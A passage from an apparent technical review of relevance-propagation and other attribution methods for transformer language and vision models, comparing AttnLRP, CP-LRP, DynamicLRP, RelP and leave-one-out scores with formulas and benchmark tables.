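The attention rules accounted for about half of the gain on LLaMA 2 and less than half on Mixtral. With these rules alone, the next-word result would still have been below that of gradient-weighted rollout. On Flan-T5, which has neither of the other layer types, they raised accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.94. The experiments therefore support sending relevance through attention weights, but they support AttnLRP's treatment of the other products about as strongly.

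AttnLRP also assigns relevance values to activations inside the model. Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responded to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron they had linked to sweets, the model placed the bear in a candy store. The amplified neuron might have caused this change by itself, so switching off only the cold neuron would have been a better test of that neuron's role.

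### The gamma rule for images

On image transformers, backward passes tend to produce noisy maps. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become erratic in deep networks, and they saw no such noise in language models. Their remedy is the gamma rule, an older variant of the epsilon rule that strengthens the contributions with the same sign as the sum. Let $z_{ij}$ be what input $i$ adds to the sum $z_j$. If $z_j$ is positive,

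$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma\max(0,z_{ij})}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k\max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j$$

If $z_j$ is negative, the minimum replaces the maximum. For the contributions of −0.8 and +0.6 in the "not good" example, $\gamma=0.25$ shrinks the epsilon rule's multipliers from 4 and −3 to 2.5 and −1.5. The multipliers approach 1 and 0 as $\gamma$ grows, so a larger $\gamma$ suppresses noise but also hides opposing evidence.

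For the Vision Transformer, Achtibat and colleagues used $\gamma=0.25$ in the convolutional layer that processes the patches and 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention. The table shows the area between the curves on ImageNet photographs for the base model and two larger ones. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered versions of each image.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
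|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Switching CP-LRP to the gamma rule raised its result by 1.9 to 3.5, while sending relevance through the attention weights added no more than 0.2. The softmax step also takes more computation here because the researchers used a variant for images that keeps only positive contributions. They recommend skipping this step in image models when speed matters.

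These results depend on a good choice of $\gamma$. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the best combination of rules with the same kind of perturbation test that they used for the comparison. This probably favours their method somewhat, although they also tuned several of its competitors. They warn that other models may need other values. LXT's *Quickstart*, a tutorial for their software, suggests trying 15 combinations and judging the maps by eye. This is convenient, but the most plausible-looking map may not be the most faithful.

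### Cost and implementation

AttnLRP takes one run of the model and one backward pass, however long the text is, while leave-one-out scores need a run for every token. The backward pass needs more memory because it uses intermediate results from every layer. Programs can save memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest, which requires a second forward run. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues could not fit a 70-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token prompt on four 40-gigabyte GPUs, although leave-one-out was possible on the same machine.

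The original software, LXT, computed the relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues showed that detaching parts of the model, as for CP-LRP, gives the same scores. A product needs only this change:

$$\hat z=\tfrac12\,ab+\bigl[\tfrac12\,ab\bigr]_{\text{detached}}$$

The value of $\hat z$ is still $ab$, but each factor now receives half the relevance. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is identical to Gradient×Input. In the attention heads, the code for the two methods therefore differs only in how it handles the products. CP-LRP detaches the attention weights, while AttnLRP halves the gradients.

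Arras and colleagues released this version as the LRPx toolbox. In their measurements, it was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. LXT has since adopted the approach. Others have also built on it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples to estimate how strongly a forecast depends on it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that process more than text.

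LXT's project page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, warns that the software's scores for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. It gives no reason, but an attention sink is one possible cause. The page also states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

GPT-2 presents another difficulty because most of its output logits are negative. This doesn't affect its predictions, since the final softmax also depends only on differences, but it does affect relevance, which starts from the logit itself. If the chosen word has a logit of −50 and every other word has −60, the chosen word is by far the most likely, but the relevance to be divided is −50, and the signs in the map may be reversed. The tutorial recommends explaining the chosen logit minus the average of all logits, which here is about +10.

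### Rules for arbitrary architectures

LXT needs a modified copy of each model family it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows that graph backwards.

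The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch keeps neither $a$ nor $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues backwards until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then completes the division and passes the result along the steps it has already taken. In DynamicLRP, a postponed calculation like this is called a promise.

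DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92 per cent) in 15 models. The models included Whisper, a speech recognizer, and Mamba, a language model without softmax attention. Coverage measures only whether a rule exists for each operation, so high coverage doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias measured explanation quality on only four models, which did not include Mamba or Whisper.

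In two of these tests, which involved answering questions about a text, the top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer for 93.70 per cent of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per cent with Flan-T5-large. On a Vision Transformer, the area between the curves was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96. On VGG16, an older image network without attention, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP toolbox.

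The Vision Transformer test skipped the softmax, so it provides no evidence about sending relevance through the attention weights. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for addition is also questionable, because it splits relevance according to absolute size, like the rule in Bach and colleagues' counterexample.

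## How the methods are tested, and how they rank

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods compared, and they use different tests. A deletion test counts an attribution as correct if removing high-scoring tokens changes the output. Tests with annotated evidence, such as the marked answer passages for Mixtral, check whether high scores fall on the words that people marked. Other tests overwrite activations inside the model and check whether the scores predict the effect. All of these tests rest on assumptions that can fail, and they rank the methods differently.

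### Deletion tests and unnatural inputs

Deleting tokens can leave an odd fragment such as "the film was not", and a deletion curve can't show whether the model's confidence fell because evidence was missing or because the fragment was odd. *Noiser* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for text than for images, because masking part of a picture usually leaves the rest meaningful, while even a slight change to one token's embedding can make a text unnatural for the model. Noiser therefore limits the noise it adds to the embeddings so that the original prediction stays the same.

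The choice of replacement can reverse a result. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations in several languages, first by deleting tokens and then by filling the gaps with retrieved text. GPT-2's faithfulness score on Hindi rose slightly with the retrieved text, from 65.4 to 68.8 per cent. Llama 3.1's scores dropped to 35.1 per cent on Hindi and 37.3 per cent on Chinese, low enough for the paper to call the explanations anti-faithful. *ICE* concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and replacement.

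Removing one token at a time would take too many runs for long inputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, therefore sorts the tokens by the absolute size of their scores and removes them in at most 20 groups. With 1,000 tokens, each group has 50. If "not" and "good" are in the same group, swapping their scores leaves the curve unchanged, so the test would miss the kind of error that context mixing causes between neighbouring words. Because the tokens are sorted by absolute size, the curve also does not depend on whether a score is positive or negative.

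### Whether the sign matches the effect

The violation test by Liu and colleagues directly checks the sign of a token's score. It replaces the token whose score $w$ has the largest absolute value, so it also covers methods with negative scores. A violation occurs when $w\,\Delta C<0$, where $\Delta C$ is the resulting fall in confidence.

The researchers averaged over three ways of removing the token, so that the result depended less on any one of them. They deleted it, set its attention weights to zero, or replaced it with a mask token. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, and every method had some violations.

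Common measures did not detect these errors. On LXMERT, explanations that failed the sign test scored nearly the same on sufficiency and comprehensiveness as those that passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that these measures remove so many tokens that a wrong sign on the first one has little effect on the total score.

Raw attention had a violation rate of 31 per cent on Yelp reviews and 28 per cent on news topics. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced these rates to 2 and 3 per cent. Using only the absolute value of the gradient, which keeps every score positive, still reduced them to 15 and 7 per cent. The missing sign therefore explains only some of raw attention's failures. In many others, the weight was on the wrong token. The models for these two datasets were recurrent or convolutional networks with a single attention mechanism. The gradient-weighted scores did worse on transformers.

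The test also counts a tiny rise in confidence as a full violation. Replacing "dreadful" in "a dreadful, awful film" may barely change the prediction, and whether confidence rises or falls could be an artifact of the replacement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replacing tokens limits the test.

### A benchmark with known subjects

Testing against annotated evidence avoids unnatural inputs, because the tester never changes the text. Arras and colleagues built the most careful comparison of this kind for the methods in the previous sections. They started from an existing collection of natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used a grammar parser to identify each verb's subject and discarded invalid and trivial cases, which left 29,000 samples.

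The attribution explains a difference between two logits, the one for the verb form the model chose minus the one for the other form. This contrastive target matters because many words make any verb more likely, and their effects on the two forms largely cancel. What remains should mostly be evidence about singular and plural. The researchers used only sentences for which the model chose correctly, and they measured four things:

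- whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens
- the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, ¼ if it ranks fourth, and averages these values
- the share of all positive relevance that fell on the subject
- the share of tokens with the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on all six models. Arras and colleagues call CP-LRP "LRP". They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

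| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
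| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

No method ranks first on every model. AttnLRP clearly leads on both Llama models but comes third on both GPT-2 models, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. The length of the gradient, the simplest score in the table, slightly beats AttnLRP on BERT-base but is close to random on Llama. The GPT-2 results therefore support holding attention weights constant, but the Llama results count against it.

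The choice of measure matters less, but it can also change how the methods rank. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject higher than CP-LRP did, but CP-LRP assigned the subject a larger share of its positive relevance (0.367 against 0.342).

Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families, since most of the components are similar. AttnLRP's rule for feed-forward products may contribute to its lead on Llama, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no such products. In example maps for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both the subject and the beginning-of-text marker. That marker is the usual attention sink, and its high score could lower the subject's rank.

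### What the annotations take for granted

The sign measure was uninformative. Gradient×Input did best, with results of about 0.5 to 0.6, but random scores reached 0.5. AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit did worse than random. The length of a gradient is never negative, so it can be correct only about the subject. Its result of 0.041 on BERT is roughly the subject's share of all tokens.

The measure fails because words other than the subject can be evidence for the verb's form. In "these keys are", the word "these" also indicates a plural verb. If a model relied on "these", a faithful attribution would give that word a positive score, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. BERT reads in both directions, so it might even use a word after the verb, such as "themselves". The other three measures share this problem to a lesser degree. They are based on the assumption that a model gets the verb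 right by finding the subject. Arras and colleagues suggest artificial tasks as a complement, because they give better control over such shortcuts.

The labels can also be wrong. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. On that model, correcting the labels changed the score more than switching between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP did. The corrected labels depend on an automatic parser, which also makes errors, but Arras and colleagues do not expect these to affect the comparison noticeably.

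The right answer is more certain with simulated data. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses simulated time series in which the past values that determine each new one are known. The researchers trained a transformer to forecast the series, used AttnLRP to find the most relevant inputs, and compared these with the true causes. The results matched or beat those of established methods for finding causes in such data. A wrong answer could still mean that either the attribution failed or the model learned the wrong pattern.

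### Overwriting activations inside the model

Activation patching tests the parts of a model instead of its input. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on a second, slightly different prompt, and stores the activations from both runs. The original prompt then goes through the model again, but one component, such as an attention head, receives its activation from the second prompt. The change in the output is the component's effect:

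$$c(n)=\mathcal L\bigl(x_{\text{original}}\mid n\leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})\bigr)-\mathcal L(x_{\text{original}})$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation and $\mathcal L$ is the output of interest, for example the difference between two logits. Each component needs its own run, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient:

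$$\hat c(n)=\bigl(n(x_{\text{patch}})-n(x_{\text{original}})\bigr)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this formula with the coefficient that LRP uses to divide relevance. A component's relevance is its activation times this coefficient. The method still needs two forward runs and one backward pass.

They tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in a pair might be "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The second prompt swaps the two names. The table shows the correlation between each estimate and the effects from real patching for five of the eight models.

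| Component and estimate | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors, attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.684 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Hidden vectors, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs, attribution patching | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention outputs, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
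| Feed-forward outputs, attribution patching | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.717 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
| Feed-forward outputs, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

RelP agreed better with real patching than ordinary gradients did in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, the exception being the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The most striking improvement was for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 large, where ordinary gradients had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006) and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the study, at 0.55 to 0.62.

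These results support only some of the LRP rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the rule that holds attention weights constant as an option for transformers, but they did not use it in their experiments. They changed the treatment of normalization, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, feed-forward products, and left the gradients through attention unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence for correcting normalization and activation functions, in line with Ali and colleagues' results on input words, but it doesn't show whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. The gains were smallest for attention outputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the rules for attention more carefully could help.

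A second experiment, on verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, used RelP to find sets of internal features that could reproduce the model's behaviour alone. These sets worked about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and needed ten steps here. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) cites later work in which RelP located influential feed-forward neurons for various tasks.

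### The answer depends on the replacement

Patching measures each component's effect, which can be compared with its score, but that effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose an activation of 3 adds twice its value, or 6, to the output. Replacing it with 2.5 from a second prompt lowers the output by 1. Replacing it with zero lowers the output by 6, and replacing it with an average value of 4 raises the output by 2. The same component appears weakly helpful, very helpful or harmful, depending on the replacement.

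A second prompt that resembles the first is usually the most natural choice, but it limits what patching can show. In the example with Ben and Anna, patching shows which components distinguish the two names. A component that detects that a name should come next has nearly the same activation in both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, although the model could not complete the sentence properly without it. The method also requires a suitable second prompt, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that they tested only single-token predictions for which such pairs were available.

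### Comparisons on newer models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no second prompt. It takes the output matrix's vector for the chosen token and carries it backwards through the network. At every layer, a component's score is the dot product of its output with the resulting vector.

At each attention head, half of the backward signal follows the value vectors, a quarter follows the queries and a quarter follows the keys. In a gated feed-forward block, each of the two factors gets half. AttnLRP's equal splits give the same shares, and the method also uses AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax. Its results are therefore indirect evidence about AttnLRP, although the comparison included no version of LRP.

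In the test on input tokens, the researchers removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. They removed the highest-scoring tokens in one run and all the others in a second run, and measured the area under the curve of the correct token's probability in each. The table shows the second run's area minus the first's, so higher is better. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a text, and judging film reviews. DePass splits hidden vectors into contributions and passes these forward through the model.

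| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: facts | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Llama 3.1 8B: reviews | Qwen3 4B: facts | Qwen3 4B: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 8.12 | 1.11 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 | 14.79 | 46.37 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 | 12.85 | 79.86 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 | −3.46 | 22.31 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 | 7.41 | 1.17 |
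| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 | 20.50 | 52.45 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 | 15.83 | 81.93 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation did best in four of the five columns, but average attention from the last token came within 2.4 points of it on both question sets, where the answer is in one short passage. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that direct attention is a fair guide to which document a model used. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, attention fell far behind with Llama 3.1, but with the older Llama 2 7B, average attention did better, at 31.85 against 26.32. Rollout, which multiplies raw weights across layers, did worse than average attention in every column.

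Zeroed embeddings are unnatural inputs too, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with real activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 prompts like the one about Ben and Anna. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, it was 0.905. The method can find the important heads, but its ranking of all the heads would mean little.

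In the researchers' component tests, switching on only the highest-scoring heads and neurons raised the probability of the right name to more than 140 per cent of its original value, because the components that lower it were still off. This increase improves the test score, even though a partial model that is far more confident than the whole model is not a faithful copy of it. On this task, ranking heads by the strength of their activations scored 92.92, compared with 86.87 for Layer-wise Target Propagation.

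Giving nine tenths of the feed-forward signal to the gate, instead of half, raised the component score on the same task from about 88 to 153 but worsened the scores for words in film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues keep the equal split as the default for all tasks. They warn that the method ignores some interactions between components and needs a lot of memory for very large models and long texts.

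AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed similarly in a test on language models' real mistakes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures in instruction following, programming, mathematics and agent tasks. In its perturbation test, AttnLRP scored 1.7 tokens and CP-LRP 2.0, a difference the paper calls marginal. Both gave more weight than gradients did to words stating a constraint, such as "not allowed". AttnLRP's maps were more concentrated, but the paper concludes that either method would be suitable for diagnosis.

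When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a fact in the prompt may affect an early step of the reasoning, which then determines the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through these steps instead of attributing the answer directly to the prompt. In deletion tests that removed whole sentences, this improved all five underlying attribution methods in each of 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, by 11 per cent on average. Direct attribution has a similar flaw to reading a deep attention map, because a generated sentence also carries content from earlier ones.

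### Changing relevance to change the answer

Relevance scores can also be tested in practical use. If the scores reflect what drives an answer, shifting them should change the answer in a predictable direction. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* applies this idea to models that describe things that aren't in the image or sound recording they are given. Before each token is produced, the method makes small changes to the model's keys and values that move AttnLRP relevance from the text to the image or sound. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones, and the method discards the changes after each token.

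On questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", this raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent, but that of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 85.3 to 86.4 per cent. In LLaVA's image descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, but the descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

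An increase in accuracy could come from disturbing the model in almost any way, so the researchers repeated the procedure with different targets. All other settings were the same:

| Direction of the shift in relevance | Accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 83.24 | – |
| Towards random tokens | 83.35 | +0.11 |
| Towards the whole image | 90.44 | +7.20 |
| Towards the object in question | 92.12 | +8.88 |
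| Away from the whole image | 82.65 | −0.59 |
| Away from the object in question | 79.82 | −3.42 |

Random shifts had almost no effect, and all the other changes went in the expected direction. This is stronger evidence than a plausible map, because it connects the scores to what the model does. However, the researchers ran this comparison only on questions about objects that were present. The right answer was always "yes", so a shift that made the model say "yes" more often would also have raised accuracy. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the main results also improved, and they include questions about absent objects.

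The comparison also varied the tokens but not the attribution method. It supports using AttnLRP as a signal for steering a model, but a simpler gradient-based score might have worked too.

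## Where relevance propagation gives doubtful answers

Moving AttnLRP relevance towards an image changed a model's answers in the expected direction, so the scores contain information about the model. But they can also depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation, even when the arrangement doesn't affect the output. You et al. (2025) showed this, and also found that relevance scores agree only moderately with leave-one-out scores in BERT.

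### The same function, different scores

Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the relevance to divide is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, but a product of three numbers takes two multiplications. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step is 6 × 4. The 4 receives 12, and the other 12 splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 instead:

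| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out scores do not depend on the order, because setting any factor to zero always reduces the output from 24 to 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) says that an attribution method should give the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, a property it calls implementation invariance. Gradients have this property because the chain rule produces the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. LRP was already known to lack it for some arrangements of ReLU functions, and You and colleagues proved that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks it too.

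They then tested the rule on linear attention, which has no softmax between its two matrix products, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. With the first grouping, the values receive half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. With the second, the queries receive half. They trained a small one-layer network on handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and it classified 85 per cent of them correctly. With the same weights, the AttnLRP scores from the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79.

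The scores from the two groupings had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, so neither grouping was clearly right. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both groupings, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. Implementation invariance therefore does not guarantee that a method measures the effect of removing an input.

In standard attention, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much the problem affects ordinary transformers. It matters more for hybrids with linear attention layers, because the running state in basic linear attention is the product of keys and values, which corresponds to the second grouping.

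Consecutive linear layers cause no such difficulty under the epsilon rule if $\epsilon$ is negligible. If the first layer has weights $w_{ij}$ and sums $z_j$, and the second has weights $u_{jk}$ and outputs $y_k$, the intermediate sum cancels:

$$\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{z_ju_{jk}}{y_k}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}u_{jk}}{y_k}$$

Merging the two layers into one gives the same scores, except under rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an example with an image classifier in which some regions of the picture cannot affect the output. An extra layer let these regions contribute through neurons whose effects cancelled, so the output stayed the same. A rule that followed only positive contributions then moved nearly all the relevance to these regions. The gamma rule, which AttnLRP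 uses for images, approaches this positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows.

### Merging operations before propagation

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, reply that LRP describes how messages pass through a network, so its results depend on the network's structure by design. This defence is fair when two networks reach the same answer in meaningfully different ways, but less convincing when they differ only in the order in which they multiply three numbers.

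They also propose a remedy called canonization, which, before the backward pass, rewrites the network as an equivalent one with fewer operations. Batch normalization, for example, applies a fixed scaling and shift after training, so a neighbouring linear layer can absorb it. They tested this on four types of image classifier and a visual question-answering model. Canonization generally improved the explanations, but the benefit depended on how quality was measured. None of these models was a transformer, and the normalization in transformers is harder to merge because its divisor changes with the input.

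You et al. suggest merging larger parts of the attention block in a similar way, but they leave developing a remedy to future work. In the example, a single rule for products of three factors could assign 8 to each number, whatever the order of multiplication.

DynamicLRP, by Lee and Millan Arias, instead defines its rules for single operations. This makes it easier to apply to new models, but also makes the result depend more on the order of those operations.

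### Agreement with leave-one-out scores in BERT

You et al. also compared methods on two BERT-base models that classify film reviews, one for single sentences from the SST dataset and one for full reviews from IMDB. They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by masking one token at a time.

They also measured the gap between two deletion tests, one removing the least relevant tokens first and one the most relevant. A larger gap is better:

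| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, their correlations were practically equal and CP-LRP had the larger gap. These results do not establish that either method is better overall. AttnLRP led on Llama in Arras and colleagues' benchmark, which is another reason not to generalize from BERT.

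The correlations also depend on how the scores are rescaled. You et al. rescaled every set of scores to sum to one. If the original sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and can turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

You et al. conclude that sending relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, but their comparison with CP-LRP does not isolate that step. CP-LRP sends no relevance through the softmax, but it also gives the value vectors all of the relevance instead of half. Testing a version that gave the value vectors half of the relevance and discarded the rest would show which change matters.

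### Which layers make the difference

To locate the error, the researchers used CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some layers and AttnLRP's in the others:

| Layers treated as in CP-LRP | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Layer 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
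| Layers 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| Layers 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the second half of the network accounted for the whole improvement in correlation. You et al. take this as evidence that treating attention weights as constant helps most in the middle and later layers. The IMDB correlations do not support that conclusion. They rose slightly when the weights were treated as constant in the first half, and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when this was done only in the last two layers. The change to the last two layers also increased the deletion gap from 6.36 to 6.67, so it improved one measure and worsened the other.

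The SST deletion gap was also sensitive to single layers. It fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when layer 1 was added to the other eleven. The 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP looks unimportant by comparison.

### Two possible errors in the softmax

You et al. propose two explanations for the softmax error, one of which is that softmax divides attention equally when all the scores are equal, even if the input contains no evidence. LRP would then spread relevance over tokens that had no influence. This explanation is doubtful for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule multiplies the relevance of each score by the score itself, so if all the scores are zero, none receives any relevance.

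Their other explanation is that a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes in the scores, while removing a word can cause a large one. The approximation can overestimate or underestimate the effect. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 10, and so a weight of 0.5. Lowering one score to zero reduces that token's weight by almost 0.5, but the approximation predicts a fall of 2.5, which is impossible because weights lie between 0 and 1. If the scores are 6.9 and 0 instead, the first token has a weight of 0.999. Lowering its score to zero again reduces its weight by about 0.5, but the approximation predicts a fall of only 0.007.

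### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

Leave-one-out scores had a smaller deletion gap than both forms of LRP, and on IMDB the gap was less than half as large. This may be partly because the IMDB deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens. A long review often expresses the same judgement several times, so removing one token changes little even if removing 16 would change a lot.

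The extreme case is "a dreadful, awful film", where either adjective is enough. Let the output be 1 with both words and 0 with neither. The table compares this case with two others. The last column gives each word's Shapley value, its average effect over both orders of adding the words:

| How the words work together | Output with only one word | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
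|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives both words zero in the first row, as it would if the model ignored them. The Shapley values show that the words matter, but they are the same in all three rows.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They consider it desirable for repeated text to score zero. In their opening example, one person gives directions to a café and a second person repeats them, and they want the first person to get the credit. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so under their measure neither person gets any. An auditor using these scores could overlook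 a harmful instruction because it appeared twice.

Researchers usually approximate leave-one-out because it needs a separate run for every token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all the scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a number of runs of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one, and the guarantee requires the effects of combined changes to shrink quickly as more changes are combined. The researchers found signs of this in Llama 3.2 1B and tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task. If it works as well on larger models, speed will be a weaker reason to use LRP as a substitute for leave-one-out.

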